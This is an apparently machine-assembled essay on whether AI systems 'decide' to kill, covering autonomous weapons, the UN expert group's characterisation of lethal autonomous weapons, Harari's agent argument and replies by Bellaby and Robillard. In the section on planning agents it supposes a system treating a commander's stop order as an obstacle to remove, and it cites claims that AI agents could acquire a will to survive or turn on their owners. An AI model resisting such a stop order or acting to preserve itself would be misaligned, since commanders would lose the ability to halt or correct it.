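# Does AI decide to kill? Machine decisions, delegated force and human control of weapons

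## How weapons pick targets, and two senses of "decide"

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of those already in service are defensive. The Observer Research Foundation's *Towards policy clarity* lists air and missile defences, "active protection" systems fitted to vehicles, some missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Governments have debated restricting such weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. Reports of autonomous weapons on current battlefields have made the debate more urgent.

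These weapons also figure in a wider dispute about artificial intelligence. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often say that an AI system, unlike a bomb, can decide whom to kill. Some critics answer that only people decide, and that a machine carries out their choice. Others accept that machines could make such decisions and want to forbid it, while several governments hold that a machine may pick targets within limits that people set. Much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the word "decide" and from vagueness about who or what does each part of a strike.

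### The steps of a strike

Armies break the picking of a target into several steps. In an attack on a column of tanks, for example, a headquarters first sets the aim, which might be to keep the enemy's armour away from a bridge. A reconnaissance drone finds candidates, say eleven warm shapes on a road. Identifying them means working out whether they are tanks or grain lorries. Selecting means choosing which of the tanks to hit. A commander approves the strike after weighing what else is near the road. Then a crew engages the chosen tank by firing a missile at it.

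Real procedures have more stages than these six. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's cycle for planned strikes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political guidance first limits the kinds of target planners may consider. Analysts locate candidates, gather information on each, check the intelligence behind it and assess whether it is a lawful target. Planners then rank the remaining targets. Immediately before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Since people always do some of this work, Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon.

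A person's only part may be to describe in advance what counts as a target. This description is called a target profile, which *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, defines as the set of conditions under which a weapon with sensors will apply force. It can be as simple as a weight on a plate or as complex as a learned image of a tank seen from above.

Four kinds of device divide the steps differently.

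| Step | Anti-personnel mine | Automatic missile defence | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon that hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | People, when they lay it | People, when they switch it on | People | People, before launch |
| Finding | Nothing searches; the victim comes to the mine | Radar | Software, from sensor and intelligence data | The weapon's sensors |
| Identifying | A pressure plate or tripwire | Software, from speed and direction | Software suggests, people check | The weapon, against its target profile |
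| Selecting | Whoever sets it off first | Software | Software ranks, people pick | The weapon |
| Approving | Nobody, after the laying | Nobody, or an operator with seconds to object | A person | Nobody, after the launch |
| Engaging | The fuze | The gun or interceptor | A separate weapon | The weapon |

The mine is the oldest and simplest of these weapons. Pressure or movement sets it off, and it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, during the war or after it. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* therefore classes it as automated, meaning that it follows fixed rules, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with little human input. This distinction is hard to apply, because Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that people usually count as autonomous, also follows fixed rules.

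Sari describes how Harpy works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off. People have judged beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be. The munition does the rest, including selecting which radar it hits. SPICE-250, a guided bomb from another Israeli firm, does more of the targeting itself. In one mode it learns what a type of target looks like and compares that with what its camera picks up, so it uses visual features as a proxy for the facts that make something a lawful target.

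A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not fire, and a person must approve the strike. It can therefore fall outside the term "autonomous weapon", though Conn (2025) warns in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that its use may still lead to a large increase in civilian deaths. The table lists a person as approving the strike but does not show how much thought goes into the approval.

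### Where the person stands

Military writers sort these arrangements by a person's role in the "loop" from sensing to firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon does not fire until someone approves. With a person on the loop, it fires unless someone vetoes it. With nobody in or on the loop, it selects and engages targets after activation without further human action.

The boundary between a veto and no involvement is not sharp. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a set area. A commander can switch it off, but the entry does not count the commander as on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself once it is on. The entry also puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome in this group, because a person's ability to watch and react falls so far short of the machine's. If an off switch were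 enough, all three would count as having a person on the loop. In practice, a veto counts only if a person has the time and the information to use it.

The same hardware can also change category from one launch to the next. The United States (2020) gave the CCW talks the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, and autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself.

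### How the UN experts describe an autonomous weapon

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 on a text about "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The opening paragraph, which the experts call a characterisation to avoid calling it a definition, went through many versions. In November 2024 they provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

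Replacing "and/or" with a plain list created a risk that a government could claim its weapon was not autonomous because its engineers had written the description of a tank, so people had done the identifying. According to the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair added clause A to address the worry that "identify" would narrow the text. Under clause A in the December draft, a system still counts as a LAWS even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without that clause, hardly any weapon would qualify, since someone always sets the parameters.

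Later drafts added a second sentence to clause A, which excludes a system from the characterisation when people have chosen the specific target or group of targets. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates spent part of their last week debating where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", because the second phrase might let a system choose individual targets within a category. Ireland raised a different concern, that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it ranges.

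On 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair put an agreed reading on record. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group" means one the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category and the system determines which members of it to engage, the system still falls within the characterisation. The chair added that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, so the purpose a system was designed for does not matter. These two points are slightly in tension, because the American tank missile is capable of finding a target by itself even when its operator picks the tank.

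Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final report both contains a characterisation and affirms that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with the law. The characterisation is a working description that is not yet in any treaty.

### What the law asks, and of whom

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), imposes three duties that apply to every strike. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to check what the target is and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

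All three bind states, the parties to a conflict and individual people. The December draft also states explicitly that they do not bind machines. A drone, like a rifle, cannot break the law of war, but the people who plan, order or carry out the attack can.

Those people may have to verify a target before they know which object the weapon will hit. Sari divides the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. A commander can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether a sensor has just detected a launcher or a civilian van. When the weapon selects the target, the last task happens after launch. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from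 the same fact, that the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the exact time or place of the strike.

The ICRC holds that people must make every legal judgement, so when users activate a weapon, they must be satisfied that any strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it runs, would be lawful. Sari disagrees, arguing that there is no object to classify at activation, and would let a machine do part of the checking if its operator can foresee its performance and account for it afterwards. The ICRC's test seems workable where the class of target is narrow and the surroundings are empty, as with warships on open sea. It is much harder to pass on a road that civilians also use. Lawyers also disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" has to be. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that some accept a whole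 class of targets and others do not.

### Two senses of "decide"

In the functional sense, a thing decides when it settles which of several possible outcomes happens. In the moral sense, to decide is to choose for reasons, as someone who can be asked to answer for the choice. Most human decisions fit both senses, which is why people normally use one word for both.

A landmine shows the difference between the functional and moral senses of "decide". When a soldier buries one in a farm track, it may go on to kill a patrol the next morning, a farmer in ten years' time, or nobody. The pressure plate settles this when the soldier is far away, because a farmer's weight sets it off and a hen's does not. The mine therefore does a very small amount of deciding in the functional sense, but none in the moral sense. It has no reasons, and an inquiry into the farmer's death would question whoever laid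 the mine and whoever gave the order.

A conscript in a gun crew can decide to fire in the moral sense but hardly at all in the functional one. Officers have chosen the target, worked out the coordinates and set the minute of firing, and his job is to pull the cord. If he refuses, the man beside him will pull it, and the shell will land in the same place at nearly the same time, so he has almost no effect on who dies. He still makes a choice, though fear of punishment may excuse it, because he can ask himself whether to fire and can have reasons either way. A court could later ask him for those reasons.

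In the functional sense, deciding comes in degrees, depending on how much was still open when people let go of the weapon and how finely it sorts one case from another. A mine sorts by weight, and it may seem perverse to call that deciding, since a mousetrap would then decide too. Harpy sorts radars by their signals over a whole area, and can break off an attack. Neither needs anything like a mind to do this, and the official definitions do not require one. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explains that its definitions depend on whether the people using a weapon can rely on it to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is.

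*Warfare* has a further category, "a loop of its own", for a machine with something akin to moral agency, and holds that no such machine exists. If that is right, an autonomous weapon decides only in the functional sense. "AI can decide whom to kill" is then true only in that sense, and people who disagree about it may mean different things by "decide".

### An invented case: five drones

The following case is made up and kept simple so that the different positions can be applied to it. A commander sends five one-way drones, which explode on impact, over an area of 4 square kilometres for 40 minutes to strike armoured vehicles. The drones have no radio link, so nobody can watch, correct or recall them after launch.

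At launch the commander has fixed:

- whether to attack at all, and when the drones take off;
- the area they search, say a square two kilometres on a side;
- how long they search;
- the most they can do, which is five strikes;
- the target profile, and how closely an object must match it.

These things remain open:

- which vehicles the drones hit, and so which crews die;
- how many of the five find a target;
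- where in the square each strike falls, and in which of the 40 minutes;
- who else is standing near the vehicle at that moment;
- whether the match is correct, or the "armoured vehicle" is a tractor with steel plates on its cab;
- whether it is an armoured ambulance, which fits the profile and which the law protects;
- whether a crew is by then trying to surrender.

The limits are fairly tight, and the kind of target also reduces the risk of mistake. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats tanks as military objectives by nature. They carry a much lower risk of mistake than, say, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and has gone back to carrying civilians. The limits still leave many possible outcomes. If twelve matching vehicles are in the square and each of the five drones hits a different one, there are 792 possible sets of targets,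 and the commander has authorised all of them without choosing one.

Under the chair's reading, the drones are a lethal autonomous weapon system because the commander named a category of target and left the drones to select targets within it. If she had picked out five particular vehicles from reconnaissance film and sent one drone to each, the exception in clause A would become relevant. So would Ireland's worry, since in 40 minutes a vehicle could drive off and another could park in its place.

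Each drone decides, in the functional sense, which vehicle to strike. The commander made a decision in the moral sense when she launched the drones, and people can ask her about the square, the 40 minutes, the profile and what she knew of the traffic on the road. But if they ask why a drone struck the third vehicle in a column and not the fourth, she can say only that the third one matched the profile.

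## The view that AI decides and an atomic bomb does not

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, has publicly contrasted AI with the atomic bomb since at least 2023. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at the CogX festival in London that September, he called AI "the first tool in history" able to decide things for itself. He said an atom bomb had no such ability and that a human chose to bomb Hiroshima.

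By 2024, Harari had stopped calling AI a tool. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay introducing his book *Nexus* (2024), describes AI as an agent that makes decisions and creates ideas by itself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he said that people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, but when they invent an AI, it starts to decide that itself.

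At Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AI to a knife that chooses for itself "whether to cut salad or to commit murder" (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). In July he told a Spanish newspaper that an AI weapon on a drone could decide which of two buildings to crash into (Jiménez Barca, *Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). He again contrasted AI with nuclear energy at a London event in October (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026).

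Harari told Jiménez Barca that an agent is "an entity that makes decisions" and a tool is something its user fully controls. He also ties AI to learning, and holds that a system is not AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. Much of his evidence comes from social media. Companies designed their recommendation algorithms to keep people on the site for longer. In Harari's account, the algorithms found that hatred and fear did this best, though nobody had instructed them to spread either.

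None of this requires the machine to have an inner life. In the Davos talk, he said that AIs have no body or mind and that there is no evidence they feel anything. He also said AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which is hard to reconcile with their having no mind.

### The argument in steps

Harari speaks to general audiences and does not set out premises. Put together from his statements, the argument runs roughly like this:

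1. An atomic bomb does not decide which city it destroys. People do.
2. An AI system can make decisions by itself, including the decision whom a weapon strikes.
3. Anything that makes decisions by itself is an agent and not a tool.
4. An agent, unlike a tool, can turn its power against the people who employ it.
5. So AI threatens people's hold on power in a way that the atomic bomb does not.

Premise 1 is true in both senses of "decide", leaving aside schemes to automate nuclear launches. The Hiroshima bomb's fuze determined the height at which the bomb exploded, but not who was underneath it.

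Premise 2 is true in the functional sense, because each of the five drones in the invented case determines which vehicle it hits. Harari's own remark that AIs have no mind is a reason to doubt that the premise is true in the moral sense.

Premise 3 is a definition. It is harmless as long as "agent" means anything that decides in the functional sense, but an agent in that sense may be very simple.

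The problem is premise 4, which Harari supports with the story of Vortigern, king of the Britons, who brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. Harari complained at Davos that leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but overlook it with AI.

But the Anglo-Saxons had aims of their own before Vortigern hired them, and could see that they would do better without him. A drone that compares camera images with a learned picture of a tank has no such aims and cannot make such a judgement. Premise 4 requires a system with goals beyond the next target and some means of pursuing them. It does not require the moral sense of "decide", because a machine could work against its owners without being answerable for it. Premise 2 establishes only that a drone settles which tank to hit,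 which gives no reason to expect it to have such goals or the means to pursue them.

The knife example has a similar fault. Choosing between salad and murder means choosing how to use the knife, just as the decision to bomb Hiroshima included whether to attack and what to attack. The drones don't make that choice. The commander makes it when she launches them, and they settle only a narrower matter that she left open. "Murder" also suggests guilt, so an audience may think the example shows a decision in the moral sense, although it supports only the functional sense.

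### A stronger version

A better argument for this view leaves out mercenaries and knives and relies on three facts that can all be true of the same weapon. The weapon selects which person or object it strikes, it does so by criteria that it learned from data and that nobody wrote down, and it does so in situations its makers did not foresee. In such a case, nobody chose the outcome or even a rule from which they could have predicted it.

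Harpy, the loitering munition that homes in on radars, does not meet this description. If it dives on the wrong emitter, an investigator can open its library and find the matching entry, which somebody put there. Suppose instead that one of the five drones hits the tractor that has steel plates on its cab. The drone's image model has no entry for tractors, only millions of numbers that training adjusted until the model sorted its example pictures well. For this picture, those numbers happened to produce the label "armoured vehicle".

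Engineers have a reason to build weapons this way. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, points out that to write every rule in advance, a programmer would have to foresee every kind of situation the weapon might encounter and the right response to each. Nobody can do this, so developers give the machine examples and let it extrapolate. Bellaby calls extrapolation a best guess, which becomes less reliable the further a case lies from the examples.

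The guessing matters more when the targets are people. In what Americans call a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the target is and rely on a pattern of behaviour that they associate with militants. Human analysts have judged such patterns up to now, but Bellaby expects developers to want drones that can do it alone. A tank can be recognised by its appearance, but a learned pattern of militant behaviour might rest on which road a man drives down and how often he stops, without any officer ever having considered whether those are good grounds for killing him.

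People still chose the training pictures, set the threshold for a match and tested the result, which gives them a good deal of control over how often the weapon errs. If the tests show that nineteen matches in twenty are correct, the commander knows that roughly one strike in twenty will go wrong. But nobody knows that this tractor will be one of the errors until the drone dives at it.

### Agents that plan

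An AI agent that plans many steps makes a stronger case for the view that AI decides than a drone that matches images, because people leave more open. If the commander gives a planning system only an aim, such as keeping the enemy's armour away from the bridge until morning, it could send drones at the tanks, crater the road, hit the fuel lorries or wait for the column to bunch up. She has left open the kind of attack and its timing, as well as which vehicles to hit. According to Bellaby, developers are already aiming for weapons that would decide when to start a mission, whom to target and what type of force to use.

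*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats agency as a profile with several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. These dimensions can be used to compare the image-matching drone with the planning system. The drone would score high on autonomy, since it has no radio link, and high on impact, since it explodes, but close to zero on planning. The planning system would score much higher on planning, while its impact would depend on what people have connected it to.

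Acting for reasons is the difficult dimension. Unlike the drone, the planning system can print an explanation of why it hit the lorries and spared the road, which brings it closer to deciding in the moral sense. But the explanation may not describe what produced the plan, and being accountable for a death takes more than explaining it. An accountable person may have to accept blame, make amends or go to prison, and it is unclear what any of these would mean for the software.

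Harari's fourth premise also looks more plausible here. If the commander changes her mind and orders the system to stop, her order would be another obstacle to its aim. A badly built system that was good at removing obstacles might treat her as one too, even without resentment or ambition. To this extent, the mercenary story is better than it first looks, but it fits systems that pursue an aim over time, which most weapons now in service do not.

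### Bellaby's answer: autonomous, but without autonomy

Bellaby's article makes the fullest case against saying that an AI weapon makes its own moral decisions. The argument depends on a distinction between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously when nobody oversees its choices as it makes them. To have autonomy, it would have to be able to reflect on the principles it works from, disagree with them and rewrite them. A soldier has this capacity and should use it to refuse an unjust order. A machine that learns from examples may reach answers its programmers never thought of, but it still works within a framework they gave it. Bellaby therefore calls such a weapon an "elongated extension of its human operators" and the impression that it decides for itself an understandable illusion.

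On this account, the illusion is dangerous because it seems to relieve people of a responsibility they still have. Most of it lies with the commanders and policymakers who put the weapon on the battlefield, and a smaller share with the programmer. The soldier who presses the launch button has little causal role, much like the conscript in the gun crew. Yet as learning determines more of the weapon's behaviour, these people become answerable for particular deaths that they could neither control nor reasonably predict. Bellaby thinks this is reason enough not to use such weapons.

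Building a machine with real autonomy would not help, because no army could rely on it. The machine might weigh every life equally, including the enemy's, and conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm.

Part of this argument is weak because it relies on a test for autonomy that people also fail. Bellaby requires that a machine be able to revise every assumption it has, including the standards by which it revises them, and so on without end. A soldier who refuses an order usually acts on convictions that parents and teachers instilled. Commercial language models now refuse some requests too, mostly because companies trained them to. The fact that a machine works within limits set by people is therefore a poor reason to deny that it decides. A better reason is that a targeting system does not understand what a death is and cannot be held to account for one.

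Bellaby's conclusion also concedes more to Harari than the word "illusion" suggests, because it denies that the weapon decides in the moral sense but not that it decides in the functional sense. If commanders cannot control or predict which people the weapon kills, something other than the commanders determines who dies. The philosopher Michael Robillard would not accept even that, and holds that the only decisions involved are human ones.

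### The landmine objection

A landmine also determines who dies. If that is enough to make a weapon an agent, then mines were agents generations before AI, and Harari's "first in history" claim is wrong. If it is not enough, it is hard to see why a drone should count as an agent for the same reason.

Unpredictability is a poor sign of deciding, so it would be a weak reply for Harari to say that a mine is predictable and AI is not. When armies released poison gas in the First World War, a change of wind could determine whose trench it reached, but nobody would say that the gas chose, because it did not respond to any difference between one soldier and another. A mine is also only partly predictable, since we can know how it will behave without knowing who its victims will be.

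Bellaby's distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons fits the case better. Bellaby classes the Phalanx gun and the Iron Dome missile defence as automatic because a simple stimulus sets them off and nothing evaluates whether to shoot. The same reasoning would cover a mine, but it is less clear that it should cover Iron Dome, whose software does a good deal of sorting.

Perhaps the best answer is to ask how much of the explanation for a particular death lies inside the weapon. One can test this by replacing the weapon with another that meets the same specification, while keeping everything else the same, including the orders and the movements of everyone on the ground. A second mine with the same trigger weight, in the same hole, would kill the same farmer, but a second drone might not hit the same vehicles. Even if its image model was trained on the same pictures and passed the same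 tests with the same score, a different random start in training could lead it to ignore the tractor and hit the ambulance. The farmer's route and the trigger weight, which somebody chose, explain nearly everything about the death from the mine, whereas part of the explanation for the drone's strike lies in learned details that nobody chose.

This answer supports a difference of degree between weapons, but not the claims that AI weapons are the first to settle who dies or that they form a separate class of beings. Harpy would rank close to the mine, because any two copies with the same library should pick out much the same signals, while a planning system would rank well beyond the drone.

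### Agency without a mind

Harari calls something without a mind an agent, and so do some respected researchers. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of the Canadian research consortium IVADO, describes a tension between two uses of the word. AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has experiences or can bear moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean more by it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also notes that the conditions for agency in AI research are much looser than those for people.

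In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed an influential set of conditions for artificial agency. As *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises them, an artificial agent affects its surroundings and responds to them, runs without direct outside control, and refines its behaviour by learning from past interactions. A mine arguably meets the first two conditions but clearly does not learn. The image-matching drone is harder to classify because it learned a great deal during training. But if its makers froze the model before delivery, it learns nothing in flight, and later drones do not learn from the mistakes of earlier ones.

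Floridi has since gone further. The announcement of a lecture of his, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI as a new kind of agency, in which systems act effectively and with serious consequences but have no understanding or intention. This fits Harari's comparison with the bomb quite well, since it treats AI as something new without claiming that it has a mind.

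One objection is that this view stretches the word "agent" too far. The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants to reserve the word for something that things can be "up to". It sounds odd to say that it was up to the drone whether the crew of the third vehicle lived. It sounds less odd to say this of the planning system, which had other ways of holding the bridge.

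Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI with companies, courts and states, which are also goal-directed agents that are not human and which people routinely hold responsible. A company feels nothing, but it can receive a complaint, look into it, pay damages and change its rules. A weapon has nothing like a complaints office or a board, and this, rather than its lack of feelings, may be what keeps it from deciding in the moral sense.

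List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone who can bear it. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous, because this is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

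Gardels, who interviewed Harari for *Noema* magazine, instead compares AI systems with Adolf Eichmann in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*. He draws on Hannah Arendt's description of Eichmann at his 1961 trial as a man who organised mass murder without thinking about what he was doing. AI systems resemble Eichmann in their thoughtlessness, but they cannot be blamed as he was. Arendt could condemn him for not thinking because he was able to think, and the court could sentence him.

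Loosely calling AI models agents may also benefit the companies that make them. Timaite and Castelle (2025) point out in *Agents Without Agency* that if the public believes AI models are agents, blame can shift from companies and developers to the models. A manufacturer could therefore use the word as an excuse, even though Harari intends it as a warning.

### Capacity and authority

"Power" is as ambiguous as "decide". It can mean the capacity to settle an outcome, or it can mean authority, a standing that people confer and can withdraw, and that gives others a reason to obey. One of Harari's own examples at Davos shows that an entity can have legal standing without being able to decide anything. New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons, and India has recognised certain gods. A river can therefore own things and go to court, but human trustees make every decision for it.

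The five drones are the reverse case. They have the capacity to determine which crews die, but no standing. Nobody owes them obedience, and they act under the commander's permission.

Harari treats selecting targets as giving orders when he discusses real wars. He worries less about robots than about "AI bureaucrats", and predicts that AI will give the orders and people will pull the trigger. He reports that one camp thinks AI was increasingly giving the orders in the war in Gaza, "in the sense of selecting the targets for bombing", while another insists that people checked its suggestions thoroughly. He does not know which to believe. But being able to select targets is not the same as giving orders, which soldiers have a duty to obey. If officers approve every target the software suggests, it determines who dies because they let it, and their superiors could tell them to stop.

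Even when people have given such permission, they may not always be able to take it back. The commander can cancel tomorrow's launch but cannot recall the drones already in the air. Harari grants that engineers could shut down a single rogue system, even one trying to launch nuclear missiles, but he doubts that anyone could switch off AI once armies, hospitals and schools all run on it.

This is probably his most serious point, but it does not depend on AI making decisions. He compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could have unplugged either, even though steam engines decided nothing. People lose the ability to withdraw a technology when they come to depend on it. He also asked the leaders at Davos whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which assumes that they still have the authority to grant or refuse that recognition.

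### What else the comparison with the bomb captures

Other writers compare AI with the bomb for reasons that have little to do with deciding. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find that both technologies have civilian and military uses, can start arms races, and depend on scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for the bomb, advanced chips for AI).

They think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities. Inspectors can tell a power reactor from a bomb programme, because only bomb-making requires enriching uranium to weapons grade or reprocessing spent fuel. Peaceful and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. It is hard to move a reactor across a border secretly, but anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released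 it. Private firms also lead AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two. Harari adds that nuclear technology posed one great danger that everybody could picture, whereas AI poses hundreds, many of them hard to imagine.

Klyman and Piliero's list of differences does not include decisions. The nearest entry is that AI can resemble human intelligence. Their advice is mostly about limiting how states and companies use AI. They note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon, and they would like rivals to share AI safety technology in the same way. A lock of that kind would keep unauthorised people from using the five drones, but it would not affect the choice of vehicles, because the commander who launches the drones is authorised to have the code.

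## The view that only people decide

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that a weapon that makes its own decisions either does not exist yet or would be quite unlike a weapon. He was answering Sparrow's well-known argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow asked whom we should hold responsible when such a weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, and found no satisfactory candidate among the programmers, the commander and the machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Sparrow concluded that using weapons that create one would be unethical.

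Robillard thinks this argument is incoherent. For it to work, the weapon must make genuine decisions, or there would be no reason to excuse the programmers and the commander. But the weapon must also not be responsible for those decisions, or there would be no gap. Robillard offers two alternatives.

### Robillard's dilemma

Either the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. Robillard's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a shorter version of the argument, explains that such an agent must be able to guide itself by moral reasons and reasons for belief, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests.

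If the weapon is an agent of this kind, it is responsible for a wrongful killing in proportion to its autonomy, as a soldier in the same attack would be. But people would also have to take its interests seriously. Switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight their wars could each be a serious wrong.

If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who designed, built and deployed it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident and nobody is to blame. The same is true when a shell with a hidden flaw bursts in the wrong place, so Robillard sees no special objection to autonomous weapons in such cases.

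He favours the second alternative, though he admits he could be wrong and that machine learning might produce a system whose decisions were "truly its own". He rules out anything in between, which he calls a "weird moral chimera".

### Software as an office

Robillard compares a weapon's software to an office building full of workers. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a computer or the workers carry out a set of decision procedures.

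His point is easier to see if an office of clerks replaces the software in one of the five drones. A photograph of a vehicle arrives. One clerk measures the hull, another looks for a turret, and a third adds up the scores and sends out a slip marked "strike" if the total is higher than the number on a card. No clerk picks a victim, and most never see the whole photograph. If a slip led to the destruction of a tractor, investigators would ask who drew up the forms, who chose the number on the card and who connected the office to a missile, rather than accept that "the office decided".

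The comparison also explains unexpected results, since each clerk can follow a sensible rule while the office produces a result that none of them wanted. Robillard accepts that a weapon's output can likewise depart from everyone's intentions, but he attributes this to the blind spots of any large joint project, not to the machine's autonomy.

The office is a good analogy for Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, because people wrote every entry in Harpy's library. It fits a drone with a learned image model less well, because nobody wrote that drone's rules. A clerk who notices a red cross on the vehicle can also object and stop the slip, but there is nobody inside the drone to do that. Some philosophers, including Christian List, think an organisation can be an agent that answers for its own conduct. If they are right, an office is a poor example of something that decides nothing.

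### Allies in philosophy and engineering

Burri's *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018) also defends autonomous weapons, but does not deny that they make targeting decisions. She argues that such a decision is not morally flawed simply because a weapon made it. She considers the objection that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine. Her reply, as Arandjelović explains in *A case for "killer robots"* (2023), is that the machine does not need moral judgement if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. For instance, the commander could do the moral thinking before the launch by sending the five drones over a desert track that only military columns use, and never over a town.

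Robillard also lists Steve Kershnar's 2013 chapter "Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem" among similar views. Robillard's own position is more limited than that title. He claims only that the weapons are not wrong in principle, and he leaves aside worries about their spread and about abuse by states.

Some engineers reach a similar position with a different argument. *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) replies to a 2015 open letter in which thousands of AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It defines autonomy as a machine's ability to work independently of any other agent, and to do more than trivial things, in a complex and unpredictable environment. The paper points out that a laser-guided missile is already autonomous by that definition.

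People use the term "autonomous weapon" for several kinds of machine. One reacts to preset signals, another steers itself towards a target whose signature it has recognised, and another searches an area for a preset kind of target. Ganascia and colleagues would rather ask which functions people have delegated to software, and within what limits. They also object to the phrase "killer robot", because it suggests a machine that intends to kill and may even be conscious of doing so. They note that nobody talks about a "killer missile", although missiles kill people.

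*The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes the same point by distinguishing mechanical autonomy from moral autonomy, the capacity to choose the principles and goals one lives by. It argues that the robots and drone swarms of the near future will have only mechanical autonomy because they "inherit their goals from us."

Ganascia and colleagues were too sceptical about the technology. They expected the difficulties to delay the weapons that the open letter warned about, perhaps indefinitely. But *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in about 2024. People chose the area and AI identified the targets. The attack is consistent with Ganascia and colleagues' account of autonomy, since software can carry out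 a delegated function without goals of its own.

### "The AI decided" as an excuse

Robillard also has a practical worry. If people see what a weapon does as separate from the human decisions behind it, its designers, programmers and users have less reason to ask whether they were at fault. They are then less likely to find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again.

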